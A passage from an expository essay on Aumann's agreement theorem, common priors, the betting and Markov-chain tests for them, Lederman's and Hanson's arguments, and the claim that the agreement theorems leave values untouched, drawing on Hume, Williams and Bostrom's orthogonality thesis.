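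Cowen and Hanson accept the same conditional as Morris, but they keep the requirement of a common prior and conclude that most people who disagree are violating their own standards. Morris instead keeps the assumption that these people are rational and gives up the common prior. More examples of disagreement can't settle which choice is right, because both sides already agree that disagreement is common. Lederman describes the cases that make Morris's choice attractive. Scientists who exchange views in person and in print for decades may still disagree, as may jurors who sincerely debate a verdict through a long trial, and it is hard to say who is rational if these people aren't.

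### Whether there was ever a prior stage

The economist Faruk Gul doubted that the common prior assumption had a clear meaning. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, which first appeared in 1998, he considered two readings of the model. On the first, the model only describes what people believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. Nobody ever had a prior and no information, so it is unclear what it would mean for people to have had the same prior. On the second, there really was an earlier stage when people had a prior and no information. Gul called this reading distinctively non-Bayesian and thought the common prior was problematic there too.

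Hellman (2007) argues in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* that people receive different sensory data from birth and filter it through their own models of the world, so they never all started with the same information.

In his 1998 reply to Gul, quoted by Lederman, Aumann says the common prior assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only." On this view, a prior can stand for what a person would believe if she lacked certain information, whether or not she ever lacked it. But the reply does not settle the main dispute, because someone who thinks that two rational people can read the same evidence differently will also reject Aumann's idea.

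### A test based on betting

Gul's worry would matter less if we could tell from people's present beliefs whether those beliefs fit a common prior. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) characterises versions of the assumption without using a prior stage. The best-known test uses bets. *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a short proof that, with finitely many states, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet for which it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. Samet credits the result to Morris and, independently, to the game theorist Yossi Feinberg.

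In a small example with four states, Ann learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. The table gives the probability each assigns to a state after learning which pair contains it, and a bet between Ann and Bob.

| State | Ann's cell | Ann's probability | Bob's cell | Bob's probability | Bob pays Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | 2/3 | {1, 3} | 1/2 | 4 |
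| 2 | {1, 2} | 1/3 | {2, 4} | 1/2 | −7 |
| 3 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 3} | 1/2 | −5 |
| 4 | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {2, 4} | 1/2 | 6 |

Ann's and Bob's beliefs each make sense on their own, but no single prior fits both. Bob's beliefs require states 1 and 3 to be equally likely, and states 2 and 4 to be equally likely. Ann's require states 3 and 4 to be equally likely. All four states would then have to be equally likely, but Ann treats state 1 as twice as likely as state 2.

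In {1, 2}, Ann expects to gain 2/3 × 4 − 1/3 × 7 = 1/3 from the bet, and in {3, 4} she expects to gain 1/2. Bob receives the opposite payments and expects to gain 1/2 in both of his cells. So in every state, it is common knowledge that both expect to gain.

The familiar half of Samet's result is that people with a common prior cannot agree to bet. If they did, both would expect a positive gain under that prior, but their expected gains must add up to zero.

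The other half is geometric. A probability distribution over four states is a list of four numbers, so it is a point in space. The priors that fit Ann's beliefs are the weighted averages of her posteriors in her two cells, so they form a line segment, and Bob's form another. If the segments meet, the meeting point is a common prior. Otherwise, a flat surface can separate them, and the numbers that define that surface, suitably shifted, are the payments of a bet that both expect to win. The same reasoning covers more states and cells, and Samet extends it to more people.

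A bookmaker could make money from Ann and Bob by arranging this bet and charging each of them 1/4 to take part. Given their own beliefs, both would still expect to gain, and the bookmaker would collect 1/2 for certain. This doesn't prove that one of them is irrational, because only their combined loss is certain. Philosophers commonly hold that one person's beliefs should not expose her to a sure loss, and the defender of common priors has to explain why two people's beliefs should meet the same standard.

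Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, gives a second test for a common prior, this one without money. One sequence starts with Ann's probability for some event, followed by Bob's expectation of that number, then Ann's expectation of Bob's expectation, and so on. Another starts with Bob's probability and alternates in the same way. Samet proves that each sequence converges to a number that is common knowledge. If every state can be reached from every other through the agents' cells, as it can here, a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all such sequences converge to the same number.

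In the example, take the event that the state is 1 or 4. Bob's probability for it is 1/2 in both of his cells, so the sequence that begins with him stays at 1/2. Ann's is 2/3 in one of her cells and 1/2 in the other. Bob always thinks her two cells are equally likely, so he expects her probability to be 7/12, and the sequence that begins with her stays at 7/12 from then on. Everyone knows that Bob puts the chance at 1/2 and expects Ann to put it higher. If they had a common prior, he couldn't expect this in every state.

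Hellman measures how far apart the priors are by the gap between the two numbers, which here is 1/12. If people's probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they differ by exactly this gap, so priors that nearly match permit only small open disagreements. Open disagreement is therefore limited even without a common prior.

He also shows that common priors are rare among the possible combinations of two people's beliefs, unless the number of Ann's cells plus the number of Bob's is one more than the number of states. Outside that case, almost any small change to the beliefs destroys the common prior, as changing Ann's 1/2 to 2/3 did in the example. This is a reason not to expect common priors by accident. It is weaker as an argument about rationality, because randomly chosen numbers almost never add up to 1 either, and nobody thinks that excuses incoherent probabilities.

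Small differences between priors matter more when agents also have beliefs about what to think after an event to which they gave probability zero. A *lexicographic* prior represents these beliefs as a sequence of distributions, each used when all the earlier ones gave probability zero to what has happened. Bach and Perea show in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs* that agents whose priors differ slightly in just one distribution, however late in the sequence, can have common knowledge of completely opposed posteriors.

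Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, extend the doubt about priors using infinite state spaces. They study common priors that give positive probability to everything a person might learn. In a finite model, such a prior exists exactly when there is no bet on which nobody ever expects to lose and somebody, in some state, expects to gain. They extend this betting test to infinite models, where they find that it need not correspond to any shared probability distribution. In two of their examples, Ann's and Ben's possible priors overlap in exactly the same way, yet only one example allows such a bet. Hellman and Pintér therefore prefer to speak of "consistency of beliefs". This supports Gul's suspicion that the prior stage is a fiction, but it preserves the relation between people's beliefs that economists wanted that stage to capture.

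None of this shows how far real people's priors differ. Different priors could explain why people trade shares and place bets, but Hellman notes other possible reasons, including attitudes to risk, bounded rationality, errors in communication and a lack of common knowledge.

### What people have to know about one another

Lederman rejects Morris's inference from public disagreement to different priors because he thinks that people with a common prior can publicly disagree. His countermodels relax, one at a time, the four common-knowledge assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without stating. In these models, the usual conditions hold in the state designated as actual but are not common knowledge there.

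The first concerns the prior. There are six states. A woman called Evens learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} contains the actual state, and a man called Odds learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}. Evens's prior gives every state a probability of 1/6, whichever state is actual. Odds has the same prior in states 1, 2 and 3, but in states 4, 5 and 6 his prior gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the others.

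Suppose the state is 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior, their information is true, and each updates correctly. Each assigns a probability to the state being an even number. Evens knows that the state is 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Odds knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

These numbers are also common knowledge. Each of Evens's pairs contains one odd and one even number, and her prior is uniform, so she says 1/2 in every state. Odds's other prior gives a total of 2/9 to states 4 and 6, and 6/9 to states 4, 5 and 6 together. If the state were one of those three, he would divide 2/9 by 6/9 and again get 1/3, so neither learns anything when the other speaks.

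Odds and Evens even know that they share a prior, but Odds does not know that Evens knows this. Odds cannot rule out state 3, in which Evens would be unable to tell 3 from 4 and would think there was a 50% chance that Odds had the other prior. The proof of Aumann's theorem requires the same prior throughout the common-knowledge cell. Here that cell is the whole state space, and Odds's prior changes halfway across it.

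The betting test detects this. Suppose Odds pays Evens 7 if the number is even, and Evens pays Odds 5 if it is odd. Each expects to gain 1 in every state. They have the same prior in the actual state, but no single prior fits everything they might believe.

Lederman's second example grants that rational people would at least have common knowledge that they share a prior. Leo and Ulrich know that they have the same prior, know that they both know it, and so on, but they lack common knowledge of which of two priors it is. Leo openly gives a proposition probability 2/3, and Ulrich openly gives it 1/2. Lederman thinks their ignorance of which prior they share can be reasonable even if exactly one prior is rational. He is not certain what probability that prior would give to the hypothesis that spacetime is supersymmetric, and he thinks anyone who was certain would be overconfident.

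The next condition is that people update by the standard rule. Arnheim and Diotima share a prior over six equally likely states. He learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and she learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. The state is 1, and she updates correctly. But if it had been 3, 4, 5 or 6, she would have wrongly given state 6 a probability of 1/2. So in every state she gives a probability of 1/2 to the proposition that the state is 1 or 6, while Arnheim gives it 1/3. If she had been sure to update correctly, her probability would have varied with the state, and Arnheim could have learned from it. Lederman accepts that this example only relaxes common knowledge of rationality, so it does not show that people with common knowledge that they are rational can disagree.

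The third condition is that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. Lederman describes a case in which this fails. Clarisse is looking at a distant rectangle and cannot tell apart lengths that differ by less than 0.6 cm. An eight-sided die has determined which of six rectangles she sees, and if it landed on either of two particular faces, a large card also narrows the options to two. Clarisse can know something without knowing that she knows it, because she may be unable to tell her situation from one in which she would know less. Walter knows how the experiment works but sees nothing. Lederman chooses the sizes so that Clarisse assigns probability 1/2 to the rectangle being one of the "extreme" ones, whichever she sees, while Walter assigns 5/8. They have common knowledge of both probabilities.

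Clarisse does in fact know what she knows when the card appears. The example only requires Walter to think she might not, perhaps because he regards the matter as an open question in psychology.

The simplest case drops the last condition, that people update only on truths. One person, Yes, is certain that the state is β, and would be even if it were α. Another, Maybe, thinks either is possible. The state is in fact β, so neither has a false belief. They openly disagree about β because Maybe thinks Yes might be mistaken. Most ordinary disagreements between people who respect each other include some suspicion of this kind, which Aumann's model rules out.

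Lederman admits that some of his finite examples feel artificial. The numbers have to be chosen so that nobody's announcement reveals anything. If Odds's second prior had given a different answer, Evens could have learned from his number. The examples show that being rational and having the same prior doesn't guarantee agreement, though they don't show that people who disagree usually have an excuse. A defender of the theorem must also explain how people come to have common knowledge of these facts, and an ordinary exchange of opinions does not explain it.

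The doubts in these examples are also large. In state 3, Evens assigns a probability of 1/2 to Odds having a different prior. Lederman's argument is strongest for people who have serious doubts about how others reason, and weaker for two colleagues who are nearly certain of each other's methods.

### Shared evidence that leaves people apart

Rational people may still disagree after evidence accumulates over time. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees only that their predictions will converge, and the case of the unreliable witness showed that people can agree on predictions while disagreeing about what the evidence means. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that a very small amount of uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can produce lasting disagreement.

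Suppose Ann and Bob both start at even odds on whether a policy works. Every week a source reports "yes" or "no". Its reports are independent, and each has the same chance of being correct. Ann is 99 per cent sure that the source is right 70 per cent of the time, and divides the remaining 1 per cent equally between accuracies of 60 and 30 per cent. Bob is 99 per cent sure that it is right 60 per cent of the time, and divides the rest equally between 70 and 30 per cent.

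After many years, 70 per cent of the reports have been "yes". Either the policy works and the source is 70 per cent accurate, or the policy fails and the source is 30 per cent accurate. Ann had given these accuracies probabilities of 99 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so she is now about 99.5 per cent sure that the policy works. Bob had given each a probability of 0.5 per cent, so he remains at 50 per cent.

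More reports won't resolve the disagreement, because both explanations predict the same reports. Ann and Bob now agree that about 70 per cent of future reports will say "yes", as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires, but they still disagree about the policy. This can happen however close to certain they were about the source. If the leftover 1 per cent were one in a million, divided in the same way, Bob would still end at 50 per cent. Ann could even have predicted the disagreement with great confidence at the start, since she expected the frequency of "yes" to be either 70 or 30 per cent, and neither would settle the question for Bob.

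Acemoglu and his colleagues find that whether such disagreement survives as uncertainty shrinks depends on how fast people's probabilities fall as accuracies get further from what they expect. If Bob had thought an accuracy of 30 per cent far less likely than one of 70, because it is further from the 60 he expected, he would have ended close to Ann. Probabilities fall fast enough for near-agreement with a normal distribution, but not with one whose tails are much heavier.

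The philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart question the non-dogmatic condition. They argue that two ideally rational Bayesians can move further apart even when they share an infinite and growing stream of evidence. The laws of probability do not require one person to give positive probability to everything that another thinks possible, and reasonable priors can fail to do so. For example, Ann may regard every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives probability zero to the coin being exactly fair, while Bob is confident that it is. Their predictions for the next toss will get closer as they see more tosses, but no number of tosses will persuade Ann that the bias is exactly 1/2.

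A critic can answer that Ann should have given some probability to a fair coin. That is reasonable for coins, but as a general rule it would require people to foresee every hypothesis that anyone else might take seriously, and there are too many hypotheses for one prior to assign positive probability to each.

### Where priors come from

Hanson accepts that people with different priors can disagree, but argues that rational people would rarely have different priors. *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) starts from the standard model's assumption that priors are always common knowledge, which Lederman's first examples relax. An agent in that model cannot be uncertain about anyone's prior, so she cannot reason about how she came to have hers. But people do have views about what caused their beliefs, and the causes matter. If Ann learned that an experimenter had made her believe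 that fleas sing by altering her brain, she would have reason to give up the belief.

Hanson puts the standard model inside a larger one. Each state of the larger model pairs an ordinary state with an assignment of a prior to each person. Ann's *pre-prior* is a probability distribution over these pairs. It describes what she would believe if she did not yet know which priors she and others would get. Different people may have different pre-priors.

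He then proposes a *pre-rationality condition*. Write q for Ann's pre-prior and p for her prior. For every ordinary event E, and for every assignment of priors in which hers is p,

q(E | the assignment) = p(E)

Ann's prior must match the beliefs she would reach by starting from her pre-prior and learning who received which prior. Those beliefs depend only on her own prior. So, under Ann's pre-prior, once she knows her own prior, learning Bob's gives her no further information about any ordinary event.

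In Hanson's main example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open and infinite or closed and finite, and they attribute the disagreement to their different priors. Suppose Ann's prior gives an open universe a probability of 80 per cent and Bob's gives it 20. Pre-rationality then requires Ann's pre-prior to give an open universe 80 per cent given that the priors are assigned this way, and 20 per cent given that they are swapped.

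Suppose Ann also thinks that nature was as likely to have swapped the priors in an open universe as in a closed one. The assignment would then carry no information about the universe, so her pre-prior would have to give an open universe the same probability under either assignment. That probability can't be both 80 and 20 per cent, so Ann must think that the assignment depended on the universe. If her pre-prior gives equal probability to the two assignments, and to open and closed universes, she must believe that, if the universe is open, she had an 80 per cent chance of getting the prior that favours an open universe.

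Bob must believe the reverse. In his pre-prior, an open universe had an 80 per cent chance of giving him the prior that favours it. Each thinks his or her own prior tracks the truth, and the other's does so only because the two priors are connected. They disagree about how their priors arose as well as about the universe, which is why Hanson's title refers to origin disputes.

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a 2018 blog post, Hanson summarises what each side must think as "my prior had special origins." That belief fits badly with what people know about inheritance. If a gene makes some people optimistic, siblings have equal and independent chances of inheriting it, and nobody is more likely to inherit it when optimism is warranted. Children who pick up attitudes from adults they see also have no obvious way to select the truer ones, except by using information, which belongs in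 their information partitions and not in their priors. Hanson allows that a prior might depend on attitudes typical of the whole species, but these would not explain differences between people.

This argument is better than the claim that rational people with the same information should agree, because it is about whether one person's prior is consistent with her own beliefs about where it came from. It also improves on Cowen and Hanson's complaint about self-favouring priors by showing what someone with an unusual prior has to believe about herself.

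*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (Abram Demski, 2018) discusses an objection to pre-rationality by the writer Wei Dai. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether to build a robot that assigns heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 on other coin flips. The robot knows this. Pre-rationality requires the robot's pre-prior to give heads a probability of 2/3 if the programmer chose the 2/3 design and 1/3 if he chose the other. But the programmer's coin is unrelated to the other flips, so the probability of heads should be the same in both cases. The robot therefore cannot be pre-rational while holding a true belief about how it was built.

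Dai takes this to show that pre-rationality requires an agent to believe that a rational process created it, a belief that is often false. Hanson denies that the condition depends on having a rational creator and says that agents should take account of information about how they came to exist. In his view, the robot has a prior that it should not keep. Demski agrees that something is wrong with a robot that knows its belief came from an irrelevant coin flip and keeps it anyway, even though the robot breaks no law of probability.

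Dai complains that the condition does not tell the robot how to become pre-rational. Hanson's formula does not require it to move to 1/2, halfway between the two designs, though that seems natural. Hanson replied to Demski that complete instructions for becoming rational are too hard to find all at once, and that he was adding one constraint to the list. Demski thinks this is fair for a new proposal, and compares it to equilibrium in game theory, which was proposed before anyone had a good account of how players reach one. But he adds that a lasting failure to explain how to become pre-rational would be evidence against the constraint.

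Demski's own objection is that no actual agent has a pre-prior. It is an extrapolation that a theorist adds to an agent's beliefs to state the condition, and it is unclear why the agent should care if her beliefs conflict with ones she never had. Gul made a similar objection to priors, and it is stronger here because Hanson adds another imagined stage before the first. Hanson can answer that the pre-prior makes explicit what people already do when they ask whether they would still believe something if they had been born elsewhere. The astronomers can ask that question without any formalism.

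Another objection is that people need not abandon a prior just because a biased process helped to produce it. Demski attributes this view to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. All reasoning begins with some assumptions, and nobody can trace their beliefs back through an endless series of unbiased causes. This is a plausible reply to a demand for complete justification. It is less convincing in the astronomers' case, where each would have to say that the same kind of process was reliable for one of them and not for the other.

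The weakest point in Hanson's argument is that, even if it succeeds, it supports only the claim that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors have the same prior. Leo and Ulrich have the same prior, and this is common knowledge between them, yet they still disagree. Hanson needs the astronomers to know which prior they share, and they can't learn that by thinking about genes.

### Local consistency in place of a common prior

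Yang and Brandenburger (2026) derive an agreement theorem without a common prior and show which assumptions about shared beliefs still matter. Each agent in their model has a family of events she might learn and a probability distribution for each event. A chain rule links these distributions. When one event contains another, the agent's probabilities given the smaller event must match those she would get by conditioning her distribution for the larger event on the smaller one, provided the larger event gives the smaller one positive probability.

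The theorem has three further conditions. The first, *certainty reflection*, requires each agent to be certain of her own probabilities. Clarisse fails it, because when she sees one rectangle she cannot rule out others that would have given her different probabilities. The second, *1-closedness*, requires that anything an agent would be certain of after learning an event also counts as something she might learn. The third, *local consistency*, replaces the common prior. It requires the agents to have the same probabilities given the smallest event that contains the actual state and belongs to both agents' families, but allows them to differ elsewhere.

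An example shows why 1-closedness is needed. The possible states are a, b, c and d, and both Ann and Bob are initially certain of d. Ann will learn whether the state is in {a, d} or {b, c}, and Bob will learn whether it is in {a, b, c} or {d}. The true state is b, so Ann learns {b, c} and becomes certain of b, while Bob learns {a, b, c} and becomes certain of c. It is then common certainty that Ann gives b a probability of 1 and Bob gives it 0.

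They are locally consistent, because the only event in both families is the whole state space, and they had the same probabilities there. But those probabilities assigned zero to everything that then happened, so they don't limit what either should think after the surprise. Aumann's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that every cell has positive prior probability. Yang and Brandenburger avoid it with 1-closedness, which rules out the gap between what Ann has learned and what she is certain of.

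The theorem depends mainly on local consistency. In an ordinary model with partitions and a positive prior, the smallest event in both families is the common-knowledge cell, C. Local consistency then requires Ann's probability for A given C to equal Bob's. The last step of Aumann's proof derives this equality from the common prior. So the theorem requires much less than a common prior over all states, and it doesn't need partitions, but two people must still assign the same probabilities given what is public between them. Lederman's scientists and Hanson's astronomers have public data but different probabilities, so they fail this condition from the start. Anyone who calls them irrational has to argue for local consistency directly, and the best argument so far is Hanson's question about where their probabilities came from.

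## The case that the theorems leave values untouched

The dispute over priors is about probabilities. Even if Cowen and Hanson are right, and two honest people who reason well must agree on every matter of fact, they might still want different things. A short argument suggests that Aumann's theorem cannot show whether they want the same things.

No utility function appears in the theorem's premises or proof. If an agent in any case the theorem covers had a different utility function, however strange, the premises would still be true and the posteriors would still be equal. The conclusion holds whether the agents' aims are identical or opposite, so it does not imply that their aims match.

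Lederman identifies four assumptions that Aumann left unstated, but they do not change this. They concern the prior, the rule for updating on evidence, and what people know about their own knowledge, rather than what anyone wants.

The argument also applies to learning, because updating changes Ann's probabilities but not her utility function. Shared observations make people with different priors converge, as in Savage's result, because hypotheses that predict badly lose probability. A utility function makes no predictions, so more evidence doesn't make different utility functions converge in this way. Watching Ben may show how much he cares about a valley, but supposing that he cares too much doesn't make any observation less likely.

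### An example about a dam

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that the probability of a flood is 0.2, and that a flood would reduce each one's utility by 100 units. A dam would certainly prevent the flood but would destroy a valley worth 10 units to Ann and 30 to Ben.

Without the dam, each expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. Ann would have to give up 10 units to avoid that loss, so she wants to build. Ben would have to give up 30, so he doesn't. Ann wants to build when the probability of a flood is above 0.1, and Ben when it is above 0.3.

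| Agreed probability of a flood | Expected loss without the dam | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | don't build | don't build |
| 0.2 | 20 | build | don't build |
| 0.35 | 35 | build | build |

If new evidence raises the agreed probability of a flood from 0.05 to 0.2, Ann and Ben begin to disagree about the dam. If further evidence raises it to 0.35, their dispute ends. They agree about the flood throughout, and their values never change.

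Reaching agreement on the facts can also create disagreement about what to do. Suppose Ann has seen only some old records and puts the probability at 0.05, while Ben has read a hydrologist's report and puts it at 0.2. Neither wants the dam. When they exchange numbers, Ann realises that Ben has better evidence, and they settle on 0.2. They now agree on the probability, which is all that Aumann's theorem covers, but Ann now wants the dam and Ben still does not.

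If the valley is worth 150 units to Ben, his threshold would be a probability of 1.5, so he would refuse to build even if he were certain that the flood was coming.

Some apparent differences in values are really differences in belief. Suppose Ann values the valley at 10 if it is ordinary and at 50 if a rare orchid grows there, and she is almost sure there is no orchid. Then a botanist finds one. Ann now opposes the dam at any flood probability below 0.5, and her neighbours may say that her values have changed. But the utility she attaches to losing each kind of valley has not changed, and she has only learned which kind the dam would destroy. The argument from the theorem applies only to the differences that would remain if Ann and Ben knew everything relevant about the valley, and it gives no estimate of their size.

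The claim that evidence leaves utilities unchanged is also an assumption of the standard model, not a finding about people. Someone who spends a summer in the valley may come to love it. The model can represent this only by replacing one utility function with another, and it has no rule for when doing so is rational. The argument therefore shows that Bayesian updating does not bring people's values together, though some other kind of reasoning might.

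Values can still affect whether people meet the theorem's conditions. If Ann owns the company that would supply the concrete, she gains by saying 0.4 when she believes 0.2. Ben knows this, so he can't trust the number she states. Her real probability may then never become common knowledge, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Agreement on decisions

The economists Jonathan Cave, in 1983, and Michael Bacharach, in 1985, independently extended the theorem to actions. Since actions depend on what people want, this result might seem to apply to values too. Bonanno and Nehring retell a story that Aumann used to illustrate the extension and credited to Bacharach.

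A chief of police assigns two detectives, Alice and Bob, to a murder case and orders them to work separately without sharing information. They went to the same police school, so they would reach the same conclusion from the same clues. After thirty days, each must decide whom to arrest, if anyone. The night before, they meet in the locker room and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but they don't discuss the evidence. The theorem implies that once these plans are common knowledge, both detectives plan to arrest the same person.

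At school, Alice and Bob learned a *decision procedure*, D, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible body of information. D must satisfy a version of Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If D recommends the same action given each of several mutually exclusive pieces of information, it must also recommend that action when all that is known is that one of them is true. For example, if Alice would arrest the butler whether a bloodstain turned out to be type A, B, AB or O, she should arrest him without sending the stain to the laboratory.

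The proof follows Aumann's but replaces the averaging step with the sure-thing principle. D assigns Alice's action, a, to each of her cells inside the common-knowledge cell C, so by the sure-thing principle it assigns a to C. The same reasoning applied to Bob's cells shows that D assigns his action, b, to C. But D assigns only one action to any body of information, so a = b. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the action is stating the probability of an event.

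The last step works only because both detectives use the same D. Tarbush notes that Bacharach called this assumption "like-mindedness". If Bob used a different procedure, the proof would show only that D gives a and Bob's procedure gives b, which is not a contradiction.

For people who maximise expected utility, a decision procedure combines a prior with a utility function. Suppose Alice thinks that arresting an innocent person is one and a half times as bad as letting a murderer go, and Bob thinks it is nine times as bad. Alice will then make an arrest when the probability of guilt is above 60 per cent, and Bob when it is above 90 per cent. If they agree that a suspect is 80 per cent likely to be guilty, Alice will arrest him and Bob won't. They could have common knowledge of the probability, both plans and the reason the plans differ.

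In their general treatment, Bonanno and Nehring list several aspects of a person's beliefs on which people with a common prior cannot openly disagree. One is the set of actions with the highest expected utility, which they define by assuming a single utility function for both people.

Like-minded people don't need identical utility functions. If Carl valued the valley at 20 and avoiding a flood at 200, he would build the dam exactly when Ann would. But the theorem applies only to choices in which people already make the same trade-offs, so it gives no reason to expect that rational people will come to make the same trade-offs.

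In a podcast episode with Aumann, the finance professors Berk and van Binsbergen (2022) tell managers that if people still disagree at the end of a meeting, somebody is making a mistake. They add that this depends on everyone having the same objective, because people with different objectives can reach different decisions without error. They regard differing objectives as a fault in the organisation, which should fix its incentives. That may be good advice for a company, which can pay its staff to pursue one goal, but two citizens arguing over a dam have no employer to give them a shared objective.

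When his hosts asked why people disagree so much despite having so much data, Aumann answered that they are "striving to different goals". He added that people pick out the data that fit their existing view, so more data can produce more disagreement. The second explanation is about how people form beliefs, and a Bayesian would not select data that way.

### What Moses and Nachum found

The computer scientists Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum argued in 1990 that the theorem on decisions has a flaw even for like-minded agents. In their example, as Bonanno and Nehring describe it, a police school teaches detectives three rules for a case with three suspects, A, B and C. A detective who knows who did it should indict that person. One who has cleared exactly one suspect should arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet. One who has cleared nobody should arrest nobody.

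Detective Columbo has cleared C, so he plans to arrest A. Detective Maigret has no clues, so he plans to arrest nobody. Columbo tells Maigret his plan. Maigret can infer that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but not which, so he still can't rule anyone out and still plans to arrest nobody. Their different plans are now common knowledge, although both detectives follow the same rules.

These rules violate the sure-thing principle as Bacharach defined it. Columbo would arrest A if he had cleared B, and also if he had cleared C, so the principle requires anyone who knows only that Columbo has cleared one of the two to arrest A as well. Moses and Nachum replied that this requirement is unreasonable because it applies Columbo's rules to a position he could never be in. To be in Maigret's position, Columbo would have to know that he had cleared either B or C without knowing which.

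However, the example poses little problem for people who maximise expected utility. Suppose the three suspects were equally likely at the start, and Columbo was equally likely to clear either of the innocent ones. If he had cleared A, he would have announced a plan to arrest B. So when he announces a plan to arrest A, Maigret can infer that he did not clear A, which raises the probability of A's guilt from 1/3 to 1/2. Under his rules, Maigret ignores this because he still can't rule anyone out. If the detectives acted on probabilities and weighed the possible mistakes the same way, Columbo's announcement would give Maigret the same reason to arrest A that Columbo has.

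In *Agreeing to Disagree: The Non-Probabilistic Case* (2010), Samet traces the problem to the principle's comparison of one person's knowledge in different states. If Alice knows a fact in one state but not in another, then in the second state she knows that she doesn't know it, and she lacks that knowledge in the first. So in a partition model she never simply knows less in one state than in another.

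Samet's repaired version compares two people in the same state. If Bob knows that Alice knows everything he knows, and he also knows what she has decided, he should decide the same. In his example, the two detectives investigate together until Bob goes home, and Alice keeps working into the night. Bob knows he would have made the same decision as Alice if he had her extra evidence, so he adopts her decision.

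Samet also requires that this principle could still hold if a third detective, E. P. Dummy, joined the case. Dummy graduated from the same academy and knows only what is common knowledge among the others, so Alice and Bob both know at least as much as he does. If their decisions are common knowledge, Dummy knows them and should make the same decision as each of them, which is possible only if their decisions match.

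Aumann and Hart's *Agreeing on Decisions* also gives a version that avoids Moses and Nachum's objection. Their theorem still assumes like-minded decision makers, and Samet's in effect does too, because his principle implies that two people who know the same things make the same decision. Ann and Ben violate this principle. Suppose Ben knows that Ann has all his information and more, and that she wants the dam. He can infer that she puts the probability of a flood above 0.1. He wants the dam only if the probability is above 0.3, so he has no reason to copy her. Both versions fix a problem about knowledge but keep the assumption about values.

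### Hume, Williams and Bostrom

These results show that agreement theorems do not make people's values agree. The broader claim that reason in general does not make them agree needs a philosophical argument, and the best-known one is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

Hume thought that reason can only trace logical and mathematical relations between ideas and discover facts, above all facts about cause and effect. Neither moves anyone to act without a desire. Knowing that a dam would stop a flood gives Ann a motive to build it only if she cares about something the flood would damage. Hume concluded that reason is the "slave of the passions", and he counted all desires as passions.

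Hume also argued that a desire cannot be contrary to reason because, unlike a belief, it does not represent the world as being a certain way and so cannot be false. He wrote that his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He allowed that people call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief, as when someone fears something that doesn't exist, or when someone chooses a means that won't work, but he thought the error in both cases is in the belief. He therefore held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

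Hume's picture closely matches the Bayesian model, in which probabilities represent the world and respond to evidence, utilities do neither, and a rational person combines the two. But the match is not independent support for Hume, because the model assumes that probabilities and utilities are separate. His argument has to rest on the claim that desires represent nothing. Some people reject that claim because they think wanting something involves seeing it as good, and a person can be wrong about what is good.

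Bernard Williams gave a more flexible account in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). He held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives she already has. These motives make up what he called her *subjective motivational set*, which includes loyalties and projects as well as desires. A motive that depends on a false belief doesn't give her a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and thinks that a bottle of petrol contains gin, has no reason to mix its contents with tonic and drink them.

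Deliberation in Williams's sense includes not just finding means to an end but also working out what would count as an entertaining evening, or vividly imagining what it would be like to get what one wants. Such imagining may create new desires or destroy old ones. Ben might picture the flooded town in detail and find that he cares less about the valley than he thought. So Williams's view, unlike the standard Bayesian model, allows reasoning to change a person's values.

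But the result of deliberation still depends on the motives a person starts with. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because of the family's military traditions. Owen has no motive that military life would serve, and he hates everything about it. His family may still say that he has a reason to enlist. Williams thought that such claims are false if they mean more than that it would be good if Owen enlisted. Two people who begin with different motives could both deliberate perfectly and end with different aims.

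Williams's account allows people to come to share aims if some motive belongs to every rational agent, or if sound deliberation always leads to certain aims. He doubted that there was any such route to shared aims, and the burden of proof seems to fall on those who say there is one. The dispute then depends on what counts as sound deliberation, which the agreement theorems don't settle.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim about artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His examples include an agent whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the beaches of Boracay and one that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. If the two had a common prior and common knowledge of each other's probabilities, they would agree on how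 many paperclips a given factory would make, but the sand-counter would value the factory only if it helped with the counting.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His thesis therefore doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if there were moral truths that every fully rational agent would grasp and follow, an agent could be very good at planning without being fully rational in that sense. This makes his thesis easier to defend but leaves the question about *perfect* rationality unanswered. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't show how often intelligent agents would end up with unusual goals.

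### Why economists let tastes differ

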